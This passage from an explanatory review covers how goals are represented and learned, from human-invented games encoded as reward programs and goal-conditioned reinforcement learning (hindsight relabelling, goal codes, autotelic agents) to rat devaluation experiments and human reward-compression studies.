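The scoring function describes each game g by 89 features, such as its length, whether it contains redundant conditions, and whether any participant ever did the things it asks for. The score f(g) is a weighted sum of these features. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by deleting a random piece of the program and growing a random replacement. Training then reduces the quantity

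−log [ exp f(g⁺) / ( exp f(g⁺) + Σ exp f(g⁻) ) ]

where g⁺ is a human game and the sum runs over corrupted games g⁻. The quantity approaches zero as the human game's score pulls ahead of the others.

The search starts from random programs and repeatedly alters them or swaps pieces between them. It sorts games into 2,000 cells by the kinds of activity they contain and keeps the best game found for each cell, because choosing only the highest scores would yield many near-copies of one simple throwing game. The 98 human games fall into 47 of these cells.

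A hundred new participants then rated three sets of 30 games, without knowing which were which: human games, generated games from the same cells as those human games ("matched"), and generated games from cells with no human game ("unmatched"). Their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, included the following.

| Measure | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
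| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The human and matched games did not differ significantly on any of the seven measures. The matched games were not just copies of the human ones, because the recorded play that satisfied part of a matched game was usually different from the play that satisfied its human counterpart. Unmatched games did clearly worse on understanding, fun and human-likeness. One of them, for example, has the player aim golf balls at a bin but deducts four points for every ball that lands there.

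The similarity between human and matched games is weaker evidence than it looks. Raters agreed with one another only slightly, which makes real differences hard to detect. They also read descriptions that the language model GPT-4 wrote from each game's program, instead of the inventors' own words. This kept the comparison fair but may have removed some of what made the human games seem human. Even the human games scored below the midpoint for human-likeness.

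The language of programs also explains only part of the generator's success. When Davidson and colleagues sampled about six million programs directly from the language's grammar, only 11 passed a basic test of coherence that all 98 human games pass. When they removed the two features that track what participants had managed to do in the room, the share of generated games made up entirely of parts that at least one participant had achieved fell from 76% to 29%. So the language allows far more goals than people would invent, and a theory of invented goals also has to explain the common sense that narrows them down.

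### Working out a goal from six shots

A good representation should also help an observer to recognise a goal that someone else has invented. Davidson, Todd and colleagues tested this in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, using a two-dimensional game similar to Angry Birds. Participants launched a ball among bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals, choosing only its power and angle. They invented 394 goals, gave points for various outcomes, and demonstrated each goal with at least six shots. A language model translated the goals into draft programs, which the researchers checked and corrected.

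The task was to pick out the goal behind a set of demonstrations from between two and eight candidates, all of which people had invented for the same level. With 100 levels of power and 360 angles there are 36,000 possible shots, so a computer can score every shot under every candidate. The method rescales these scores and blurs them slightly, so that a near miss earns some credit. It then assumes that a player with goal g chooses shot d with probability

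P(d | g) = exp(Q(d, g)/T) / Σ exp(Q(d′, g)/T)

where Q is the blurred score, the sum runs over all possible shots d′, and T sets how much the player's choices vary. The method picks the candidate that makes the demonstrated shots most probable together, treating all candidates as equally likely beforehand.

The model did better than chance for every number of candidates. With four candidates, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time, it beat chance in all ten versions of the levels, though Davidson and colleagues describe it as far from perfect. Earlier models of goal inference mostly dealt with simple goals, such as reaching one of several locations. Here, no researcher had listed the goals in advance, and they could include bonuses, penalties and sequences of events. But the right answer was always among the candidates. Someone watching a stranger play would have to come up with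 the candidates too, which Davidson and colleagues leave for future work.

The study compared the method only with chance, so it cannot show that programs are better than other formats. The method uses a program only to fill in the table of 36,000 scores, so a table with the same numbers and no program behind it would give the same answers. The program's structure would matter if the method favoured short programs or built its own candidates out of familiar parts.

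### Is the program in the player's head?

The fact that games translate well into programs is weak evidence that players think in programs, because the experimenters asked for games with a scoring system, removed unclear ones, and extended their language to fit the rest. In Abel and Ho's terms, the translation may capture a goal's meaning but not its form. Davidson and colleagues accept some of this, writing that the basic terms of their language may not match those of the mind. They offer their proposal as a useful way to study goals and don't claim that it explains every detail.

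Other experiments could test whether people store goals as programs. If they do, goals with longer programs should be harder to remember, and a person who invents several games should reuse the same pieces. Davidson and colleagues could not look for such reuse because they collected only one game from each participant in the bedroom. Their generator also does not account for the mental effort a long program requires. The form could also change with practice. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) presents evidence that people compress complicated information about a goal into a stable reward function. A player might begin by checking each throw against the rules and later see it as simply good or bad.

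Some evidence comes from how people interpret others. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes earlier work in which goals written as compositional programs captured much of how people infer one another's goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) reports that inferred programs accurately predicted people's actions, but leaves open whether the structure of those programs matches how people reason.

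Vague goals are harder to represent as programs. Davidson and colleagues suggest representing a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a range of programs with different probabilities. One program might count grades and another might count praise from teachers. This can describe an observer's uncertainty about what a student wants. It is less convincing as an account of a student who hasn't yet decided what doing well would involve, since working that out is part of pursuing the goal.

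People could also represent their goals largely in language. The participants invented their games and then wrote them down in English, so perhaps what they had in mind was already a sentence. Defenders of the program account reply that one representation has to support several abilities. Davidson's dissertation, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), lists planning how to reach a goal, proposing similar goals, judging progress, and telling whether someone's behaviour fits the goal. A sentence alone does not determine whether a particular throw counts, so something has to connect it to events. A mental image can show a particular throw in detail but leaves open which details the goal requires, such as whether the ball has to be orange.

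The reply shows that a player needs some way to check throws, but the player could store the sentence and work out the check only when needed. Language models now do something similar for robots. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes several systems that turn a task description into a working reward program. According to the survey, such a program can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if the available variables leave out something important, much as the throwing program would reward a dropped ball.

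### Choosing a goal

Writing a goal down does not explain why someone picks it. In *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, Byers, Zhao and Niv propose that programs can also help explain this choice, by narrowing a huge number of possible states down to the goals a person might plausibly choose.

Language models seem to choose goals differently from people. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave people and five models a task in which they chose their own goals as they learned. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which its developers had trained on human choices in psychology experiments. People explored gradually, and different people settled on different goals. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly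 badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. If the pattern holds, a language model could be good at translating people's goals into programs but still be a poor substitute for people in inventing those goals.

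## How does a learning agent act on a goal it is given?

Most agents in reinforcement learning resemble the mouse that has only learned to turn right. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and whatever goal the agent has is implicit in those weights, so giving it a new goal requires retraining it.

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input, which keeps the goal separate from the rest of the agent. Researchers write it π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given the current state s and a description g of the goal. Changing only g, the same trained policy can take the agent to the right arm on one run and the left arm on the next. The value function also takes g as an input, so V(s), which estimates the return from state s under the agent's one goal, becomes V(s, g), which estimates the return from s when the goal is g.

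This brings the agent closer to Elliot and Fryer's definition of a goal, because one part of the agent now represents an outcome, and changing that part changes what the agent does. But if every training run used the same goal, the network could ignore g and store the goal in its weights as before, and researchers would need the methods described in a later section to find it.

The idea predates modern neural networks. Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) presented an algorithm for goals that keep changing. It reused what it learned about one goal for others and outperformed Q-learning, a standard method, in a simulated world with random outcomes. Later systems kept a separate value function for each goal and trained them all on the same experience. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these with a single network for V(s, g), the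 value of state s given goal g.

The values can be arranged in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. Separate value functions have to learn each column from scratch, whereas a single network can use the similarity between neighbouring goals to estimate entries for which it has no data. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on goals in only three rooms of a four-room maze, and it could then guide an agent to goals in the fourth.

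### Learning from a failed attempt

An agent that is rewarded only for success learns very little from its early attempts at a hard goal, because most of them fail. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The player can still learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method, *hindsight relabelling*, lets an agent learn from failure in this way by treating what it achieved as if it had been the goal.

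Suppose an agent is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and has two moves to reach cell 5. A move that ends in the goal cell earns 0, and any other move earns −1. The agent doesn't know the corridor yet, so it moves left twice and ends up in cell 1. Relabelling then works as follows:

1. The agent stores both moves with the original goal, cell 5. Each has a reward of −1.
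2. It works out which goal its final state would have satisfied, which is "be in cell 1".
3. It stores the same two moves again with this new goal and recalculates the rewards.
4. It trains on both versions.

| Move | Reward if the goal is cell 5 | Reward if the goal is cell 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, from cell 3 to cell 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Left, from cell 2 to cell 1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent can learn from the last column that moving left from cell 2 reaches cell 1, and later that moving left from cell 3 brings it closer to cell 1. The new label is valid because the goal affects which moves the agent chooses but not where those moves lead. But the training algorithm must be able to learn from moves the agent made while pursuing a different goal.

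Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on strings of bits, where the agent had to match a target string by flipping one bit at a time. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible strings, so the agent would almost never reach the target by luck. It could solve the task only for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling, but easily solved it for 50 bits with relabelling. They then tested a simulated robot arm on pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lifting a box into the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and failed at all three without it. The best version gave each move four or eight new labels, taken from states that the arm reached later in the same attempt.

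Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried a more obvious remedy, rewarding the arm for bringing the object closer to the target, but every version they tried failed. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced the reward. They also found that the arm learned faster when it practised many goals, so this practice is worthwhile even for a designer who cares about only one.

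Relabelling requires finding a goal that the outcome satisfies. This is trivial when goals are positions, because the new goal is where the box ended up. It is harder for the games that people invent, because the agent would have to find a program that its bad throw satisfied.

### Describing a goal by its distances

In the corridor, a cell number is enough to describe a goal. A robot might instead receive a photograph of the finished scene, which also records the lighting and whatever else was on the table. Researchers therefore often convert the goal into a *goal code*, a list of numbers that they give the policy instead of the original description.

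Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, require two things of a good code. It should be *sufficient*, meaning that it contains enough information to reach the goal in the best possible way, and it should be unaffected by noise that makes no difference to reaching the goal. They propose to describe a goal by its temporal distance from every state, which in a world without chance is the smallest number of steps needed to get there. If the goal is cell 4 of the corridor, the code is

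[3, 2, 1, 0, 1]

because cell 1 is three steps away, cell 2 is two steps away, and so on. Suppose the agent receives a single reward of 1 for being in the goal cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of a cell at distance d is 0.9ᵈ, so the distances become the values

[0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0.9]

(In the earlier maze, the reward came with the step onto the cheese, so values there had one factor of 0.9 fewer.)

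An agent in cell 2 goes right because that leads to a value of 0.9, while going left leads to 0.729. The general proof of sufficiency works the same way. For each action, the agent averages the values of the states that might follow, then picks the action with the highest average. Since the values are exact, this is the best action. The agent also has to know or learn where its actions lead, because the code doesn't contain that information.

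When chance affects the outcome, Park and colleagues define the distance to the goal as the number d for which 0.9ᵈ equals the value V(s, g). This can differ slightly from the expected number of steps. If the agent takes either one or three steps with equal probability, the expected number is 2 but d is about 1.95.

To see why the code leaves out noise, imagine two photographs of cell 4, one with a lamp on and one with it off. Both show a place three steps from cell 1, so both have the same code. This result depends on what counts as success. Park and colleagues assume that the agent has reached its goal when it is in the right cell, whether the lamp is on or off. If the goal were to turn on the lamp, the two photographs would need different codes.

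A robot can be in countless positions, so nobody can list the distance from every state to a goal. Park and colleagues instead train one network to encode states and another to encode goals, so that multiplying the two codes entry by entry and adding up the results estimates the value. They then use the goal network's output, usually 256 numbers, as the goal code for a policy. All the training uses a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

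They tested the codes on simulated mazes and on tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. Across 13 tasks in which the agent received exact positions, they compared the new codes with raw goals under three methods of training the policy. The new codes raised average success from 34% to 41% with one method, from 33% to 39% with another, and from 20% to 23% with the third. The effect varied widely between tasks. With the method that scored highest overall, success at moving two cubes rose from 35% to 60%, while success at dribbling a football with a four-legged robot fell from 47% to 31%.

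With camera images, the goal codes did at least as well as the five alternatives on five of seven tasks. They failed completely on the other two, both button puzzles, where policies given raw goal images succeeded 22% and 65% of the time. A policy given the raw goal image can stack it on the current image and compare the two pixel by pixel. When Park and colleagues made that policy process the images separately, as a goal code requires, its success also fell to zero. The codes therefore probably failed because the images were processed separately, not because the codes use distances.

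### A code that gives the value but not the direction

Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and its goal is either cell 2 or cell 4. Both are one step away, so both have a value of 0.9. A code containing only the agent's current distance from the goal would predict the value perfectly, but it would be 1 for both goals, so the agent could not tell which way to go. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* to argue that codes learned from values can lose what a policy needs.

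They measure the loss as

Δ = I(A; G | S, Z)

where A is the best action, G the goal, S the current state and Z the code. The formula gives the amount of information that the full goal would add about the best action, for someone who already knows the state and the code. A code is *action-sufficient* if Δ is zero. If it is not, no policy that relies on the code can match the best policy exactly, however much data it learns from.

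This is consistent with dual codes being sufficient, since they list the distance to the goal from every cell. The code for cell 2 is [1, 0, 1, 2, 3], which is easy to distinguish from the code for cell 4, [3, 2, 1, 0, 1]. Hyeon and colleagues prove that if a code depends only on the goal and gives the right value from every state, it must be different for every goal. They object that such codes also keep irrelevant details. Their claims seem to conflict with the result about the lamp because the two papers define success differently. Hyeon and colleagues assume that only reaching the exact goal state counts, which makes the lamp part of the goal.

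The code can lose the direction when it depends on the current state as well as the goal, as in many *hierarchical* agents. In these agents, a high-level policy proposes a nearby subgoal as a code, and a low-level policy acts on it. Hyeon and colleagues tested the low-level policy alone by giving it subgoals from a perfect route. With codes learned from values, the policy often failed to move cubes to their targets, even though the value function usually ranked the states along the route correctly.

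Hyeon and colleagues address this by training the code together with the low-level policy, so that the code keeps whatever helps to predict actions. In a hierarchical agent, this raised the success rate from 26% to 42% with two cubes, from 16% to 41% with three, and from 1% to 28% with four. Raw subgoals contain all the information about the goal, but the agent succeeded only 27% of the time with them on two cubes and 23% on three. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to the high-level policy having to predict every irrelevant detail of a raw subgoal. A code for a hierarchical agent therefore has to be easy for the high-level policy to predict and still contain enough information for the low-level policy to choose actions.

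### A test with exact distances

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether exact distances make a better goal code. They computed the shortest routes through simulated mazes and built dual codes from those distances, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The distances were exact only for the route between maze cells and did not account for the position of the robot's legs.

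Across five maze tasks, average success was 48% with exact codes and 51% with learned ones. Exact codes did clearly better on one task and clearly worse on another. With a second training method, run on four of the tasks, exact codes did clearly better on one and made no reliable difference on the other three.

Learned codes might already have been accurate enough. To check, Sakib and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the exact distances, mainly in a large maze that a four-legged "ant" robot has to cross. In the most extreme case, the noise roughly reversed the order of distant goals. Success fell by only 5 or 6 percentage points, within the normal variation between runs. They then replaced the distances with a fixed random number for each cell of the maze.

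| Goal code in the large ant maze | Success |
|---|---|
| Raw goal | 16% |
| Exact distances | 30% |
| Learned dual code | 32% |
| Random numbers for each cell | 32% |

The random code only labels the goal cell and contains no distances, so on this maze the benefit of a dual code over a raw goal seems to come mostly from making goals easier to tell apart. But a random code would not help with a goal cell that never appeared in training, because it gives neighbouring cells unrelated labels.

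Information about the agent's own position mattered much more. When Sakib and colleagues added a random code for the ant's current cell, success rose by about 40 percentage points. The ant's observation consists of 29 numbers, only two of which give its position, so the network receives almost the same input in neighbouring places. Sakib and colleagues obtained a similar improvement without a map of the maze by passing these two coordinates through a fixed set of sine and cosine waves, which gave 256 further numbers that vary more clearly from place to place. Success rose from 32% to 84% with the learned goal code and from 16% to 71% with a raw goal, so the learned code still gave a 13-point advantage when the network had clearer position information.

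This may also explain an earlier result. Park and colleagues found that exact distances greatly speed up learning in Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that button and its neighbours. They used distance codes for both the current board and the goal, so part of the improvement may have come from the code for the current board.

The finding that accurate distances hardly matter also depends on how the network combines its inputs. Most of these agents place the numbers for the state and the goal side by side. Sakib and colleagues tried *cross-attention*, in which the current state determines how much weight each entry of the goal code receives. When both the policy and the value function used it, success with exact distances rose from 30% to 63%, but with learned codes only from 32% to 36%.

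These results may not extend beyond mazes. The sine and cosine waves work on a single pair of coordinates that locates the agent, and a robot arm moving several cubes has no such pair. On tasks with objects, Sakib and colleagues tried cross-attention but did not corrupt the goal codes or add the position waves. Cross-attention slightly lowered performance on one task and did not help with another. They also did not test agents that see through a camera. Park and colleagues and Hyeon and colleagues both found some of their largest improvements on tasks that involve moving cubes. A goal for several cubes has to specify more than a single location, so the choice of code may well matter more for these tasks than for mazes.

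### Agents that choose their own goals

In all these experiments, someone else chose the agent's goals. Schaul and colleagues set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from". An *autotelic agent* generates, selects and pursues its own goals. The name combines the Greek words for "self" and "end".

Colas and colleagues describe the cycle that such an agent repeats. It observes its situation, picks a goal and acts on it with a goal-conditioned policy. It then relabels what happened in hindsight, calculates its own rewards and updates its policy. It may also revise how it encodes goals, recognises success and picks the next goal. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic as long as it selects its goals, even if its designer has fixed everything else.

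The *goal space* is the set of goals that the agent can choose from. In the simplest case, an engineer defines it, for example as all the positions on a table where a block could be. The agent can also build a goal space from experience. A network that has learned to compress and recreate the agent's camera images can generate new images, and the agent can try to make the world look like one of them, though some may show scenes that are impossible to bring about. Goals expressed in language can be more general than images, such as "grow any blue object". A later section considers agents that take up goals from the language and culture around them.

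Choosing goals at random wastes effort on those the agent has already mastered and those it cannot yet learn. A common solution is to select goals by *learning progress*, which is the recent change in the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent has four goals and has measured its success over two successive batches of attempts. It picks at random 20% of the time and otherwise picks each goal in proportion to its learning progress:

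| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a block | 98% | 99% | 1 point | 9% |
| Stack two blocks | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 78% |
| Make a tossed coin land heads | 51% | 50% | 1 point | 9% |
| Stack five blocks | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 5% |

The agent mostly practises stacking two blocks, where it is improving fastest. A rule that favours goals of medium difficulty would instead send the agent back to the coin indefinitely, because the agent succeeds there half the time and never improves. Learning progress here counts a fall in success as well as a rise, so the agent also returns to skills it has begun to forget.

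The agent can measure its progress only on goals it has tried. In a large goal space it may never try the same goal twice, so it has to group similar goals and measure its progress on each group. Without its random choices of goal, this agent would never try to stack five blocks again, even after practice with two blocks had made that possible.

Autotelic agents are also hard to evaluate, since nobody has set them a task. Colas and colleagues suggest measuring how much of its world an agent has explored, how well it reaches goals it did not practise, and how quickly it learns new tasks. They acknowledge that an experimenter who chooses the test goals will favour those they consider relevant.

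When an agent selects goals by learning progress, its designer has still chosen that criterion. It is also not always clear whether the agent or its training procedure selects the goals. Agent57, for example, plays video games and automatically adjusts the balance between the game's score and its own rewards for exploring. Its developers did not describe this balance as a goal, but Colas and colleagues argue that the system becomes autotelic if we regard the mechanism that sets the balance as part of the agent, although this would not change its code.

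## How do animals and people hold a goal and learn from it?

An engineer can inspect a goal-conditioned policy's goal because it is one of the policy's inputs, but psychologists have to infer a rat's goal from its behavior. To test whether a rat that presses a lever for food is acting on a representation of the food, they use outcome devaluation, in which they make the food unappealing and check whether the rat presses less.

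### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported the first experiment of this kind in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how it worked:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. One group ate the pellets and then fell ill from an injection of lithium chloride. After several rounds of this they ate fewer pellets. For a second group, the pellets and the illness came at separate times.
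3. Both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

In the final stage, the rats that had fallen ill after eating the pellets pressed less than the others. To do this, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad.

The lever had to deliver nothing in the test. If it had still delivered pellets, each press would have produced a nasty taste, and even a rat with no representation of the outcome could have learned to stop pressing. Without pellets, the two groups had the same experience during the test, so any difference between them must have come from what they remembered.

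Later experiments showed that this memory depends on tasting the food again. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sugar solution in a single session and then made them ill once. The rats pressed less in the test only if they had tasted the sugar again after the illness. Apparently the illness alone did not lower the value they had stored for the sugar, and they had to taste it to learn that they now disliked it. Balleine and colleagues call this *incentive learning*. Robert Rescorla disputed that incentive learning was necessary, because hungry rats in his experiments worked less for a food after one pairing with illness, without tasting it again.

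Balleine and colleagues thought the disagreement might depend on how close each action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. After one session with sugar as the reward, half the rats received the injection immediately and half six hours later, too late for them to link the illness to the sugar. In the test without sugar, the immediate injection reduced the second action but not the first. In another experiment, all the rats received the immediate injection, and half then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it reduced the first action but not the second.

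Balleine and colleagues conclude that two processes affect behaviour. Close to the food, a *Pavlovian* process acts directly, much as the smell of a food that once made someone sick can put them off approaching it. Further from the food, behaviour depends on the value the animal has learned to give the outcome. The first action is therefore better evidence of a goal, because a rat might do less of the second, which is closer to the food, without considering what it leads to.

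Brain damage can impair an animal's memory of a food's value without impairing its reaction to the food itself. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), rats with damage to the insular cortex, a brain region involved in taste, learned to press levers and pull chains as well as other rats did. After the experimenters let the rats eat their fill of one food to reduce its value, the damaged rats adjusted their behaviour less than the others, but only when tested without food.

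### Habits and two kinds of learning

After long training, rats may keep pressing a lever in the test for a food they would now refuse to eat, because pressing has become a habit. Habits develop more readily when food becomes available only after a certain time, so that extra presses earn little, than when every press brings the next pellet closer.

Reinforcement learning has two kinds of learner that match these two results. A *model-free* learner keeps a running score Q for each action and adjusts it after each reward r:

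Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. A *model-based* learner instead stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and calculates an action's value when it needs to choose.

Suppose half of all presses bring a pellet and a pellet is worth 1. Both learners come to value a press at 0.5. An illness then lowers the value of a pellet to −1. The model-based learner calculates 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 and stops pressing. The model-free learner still has its score of 0.5. If α is 0.1, two presses without a reward lower the score to 0.45 and then to 0.405, so this learner also stops eventually. But it would slow down in the same way if it had never been ill, so the experiment needs a second group.

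Researchers also distinguish the two kinds of learning with a *two-step task*. The first option usually leads to screen A and the second to screen B, but each sometimes leads to the other screen. Suppose a monkey picks the first option, happens to reach B and receives juice there. A model-free learner will tend to repeat the first option because juice followed it, whereas a model-based learner will switch to the second option because it leads to B more often.

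*Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports recordings from single neurons in two macaques doing this task. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain's midline, responded to the combination of choice, transition and reward that the model-based learner needs. The value estimates of neurons in the caudate, a structure deeper in the brain, flipped between the two options after a rare transition. The recordings show that the monkeys' brains contained the information for model-based choice, but cannot establish that these neurons produced the choices.

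A rat that passes the devaluation test must have stored some link between pressing and pellets, and its pressing must depend on what pellets are worth to it now. The test does not show what form this knowledge takes. The rat might imagine the pellet in detail or have little more than a label with a value attached. It also might not plan step by step, since a stored list of each action's eventual outcomes would be enough. The test also does not show whether the rat has the commitment that is part of Elliot and Fryer's definition of a goal, because a rat could reconsider its options before every press and still pass.

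The way the experimenter devalues the food matters too. Suppose a rat has often been in the box when full and has learned that pressing is not worthwhile then. If it is a model-free learner with separate scores for being hungry and being full, it would pass a test in which the experimenter feeds it beforehand. Separate scores make it harder to explain how a rat passes after learning a new aversion to the food, because it has no earlier scores for that state.

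Failing the test is also ambiguous, because an animal or person may represent a goal that isn't controlling their behavior. A person who drives to their old office on the first day of a new job still knows where the new office is. Similarly, a rat that presses out of habit may still represent the pellets.

### How a need makes something rewarding

Hunger can change the value of food without illness. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) formalizes the homeostatic account of reward introduced earlier. In the simplest version, the *drive* D is the distance between the body's current state and its set point, and the reward for a step is the amount by which D falls.

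Suppose a mouse's set point is 100 units of energy and a piece of cheese adds 10. If the mouse is at 60 units, the cheese reduces the gap from 40 to 30, so the reward is 10. At 95 units, the mouse overshoots to 105, so the gap stays at 5 and the reward is 0. At 100 units, the cheese creates a gap of 10, so the reward is −10.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that seeks such rewards also keeps its body stable. The main idea fits into one line. If the gap is D₀ at the start, D₁ after one step and so on, the discounted total of the rewards is

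(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping the later gaps small. This works only if γ is less than 1, because without discounting the middle gaps cancel and only the first and last matter. The mouse would then have no reason to eat today instead of next week. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to salt, whose effect on the brain chemical dopamine depends on whether the animal is short of sodium.

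The rats' behaviour complicates this account. In experiments cited by Balleine and colleagues, changing how hungry rats were did not directly affect how much they pressed a lever for food. It affected their pressing only after they had eaten the food at the new level of hunger. So a set point may determine how good food is when the animal eats it, while the value that guides actions further from the food, such as pressing a lever, comes from memory and can be out of date.

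People also find many things rewarding that meet no bodily need. Molinaro and Collins describe an extension of the theory to *cognitive set points*, which people adopt along with a goal. Reaching the set point then counts as a reward, just as reducing hunger does. Unlike a set point for energy, a cognitive one can be new, so an event that was neutral a minute ago can become a reward.

### Learning from a picture that means success

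In 2022, Samuel McDougle and colleagues reported that people can learn from abstract images they have never seen if someone tells them which image means success. But people learn less well from these images than from points. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, which Molinaro and Collins published in *Nature Communications* in October 2026, reports six experiments on why this happens and how practice helps.

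The first two experiments used the same basic task. In each block of 72 trials, participants saw six pictures 12 times each and had to learn which of three keys went with each picture. In some blocks, a correct key earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled as the goal and the other as the non-goal. A correct key then produced the goal image and a wrong key produced the non-goal image. Participants also had to "collect" each good outcome by pressing a separate key, which showed whether they had recognised it and how fast.

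Molinaro and Collins propose that a person first holds the current goal image in *working memory*, the small store that keeps information available for immediate use. When an outcome appears, the person compares it with the stored image, and a match produces a reward that drives learning. This works immediately for any image, but it uses capacity that could have helped the person learn the keys. With practice, the person may find a *compressed reward function*, a simpler rule that keeps only what is needed to recognise success, such as "all the goal images are purple". Once this rule has moved into long-term memory, the person can apply it automatically, which frees working memory.

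Experiment 1 varied the number of image pairs in a block from one to four. Among the 54 participants whose data Molinaro and Collins analysed, accuracy was an estimated 3 to 10 percentage points lower with even one pair than with points, a difference of about two fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.41). Accuracy then fell steadily as the number of pairs rose.

Participants did not need to remember the other pairs, because every trial showed the relevant pair. They also recognised the goal image about equally well however many pairs there were. Molinaro and Collins infer that people try to build a reward function for the whole block, even when they could treat each trial separately. Another possible explanation is that the images are easier to confuse when there are more pairs.

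To separate these explanations, Experiment 2 kept the number of images the same and changed only the rule that defined the goals. Each block had eight figures that varied in shape, colour and fill, and four of them were goals. One feature was enough to identify the goals in compressible blocks, while participants had to consider all three in incompressible blocks. The table gives an example of each kind of rule.

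| Figure | Goal under a one-feature rule ("full") | Goal under a three-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full orange diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Full orange circle | Yes | No |
| Full green diamond | Yes | No |
| Full green circle | Yes | Yes |
| Empty orange diamond | No | No |
| Empty orange circle | No | Yes |
| Empty green diamond | No | Yes |
| Empty green circle | No | No |

Under the three-feature rule, any two features of a figure give no information about whether it is a goal. Without being told to look for a rule, the 51 participants in the analysis learned the keys better in compressible blocks, by an estimated 3 to 13 percentage points (effect size 0.54).

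This result has a weakness that Experiment 1 did not have. Participants were also much better at recognising goals in compressible blocks (effect size 1.40), so they may have learned the keys better because they misread fewer outcomes. However, Molinaro and Collins report that people with larger differences in recognition did not reliably have larger differences in learning, and that the learning advantage remained after they statistically controlled for recognition errors. Misreading is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may explain some of it.

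The other four experiments dealt with further explanations:

- In Experiment 3, the goal image changed on every trial, which made compression impossible. People still learned, but less well than from points, and failures to recognise the image did not explain the gap.
- In Experiment 4, the goal images stayed the same throughout. Learning began worse than with points but eventually became about as efficient, and participants came to prefer the goal images to the others.
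- Experiment 5 varied how often each goal image appeared. More repetition did not help, which Molinaro and Collins attribute to there being too many goals to fit in working memory.
- In Experiment 6, an image could be a goal on one trial and a non-goal on another. This made learning worse than when the labels stayed the same, although participants saw the images equally often.

The last result is hard to explain if people accept each trial's instruction and forget it afterwards. Their earlier goals must still affect how they judge the current outcome.

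Molinaro and Collins also measured how quickly people collected their rewards, since an automatic rule should be faster to apply than a comparison with a stored image. In Experiment 2, the average collection time fell from 422 milliseconds in the first set of goal blocks to 316 in the second, and it fell more in the compressible blocks. People also tended to learn better in the condition where they collected faster. How quickly they chose a key had little or no such relationship with learning.

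To examine this relationship, Molinaro and Collins fitted models based on the score update described earlier, Q ← Q + α(r − Q). In one, each person's collection speed in a condition set the learning rate α. This model did better than one with a separate learning rate for each condition in Experiment 2, and about equally well in Experiment 1. Both predicted more accurately than models in which collection speed affected random mistakes in choosing. So holding a goal seems to interfere with learning from outcomes, not with picking a key.

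The experiments leave the compressed reward function largely unspecified. Molinaro and Collins do not model how people get from example images to a rule, or how the rule moves into long-term memory. People might learn explicit rules, judge similarity to past goals, or do both. The link with speed is a correlation, and causation could run the other way if people who have learned the keys expect success and are ready to collect it. Every block in the first two experiments had six pictures to learn, so the models could not separate the contribution of working memory from that of slower learning. The participants were undergraduates pursuing assigned goals, so the results may not apply to goals that people choose for themselves.

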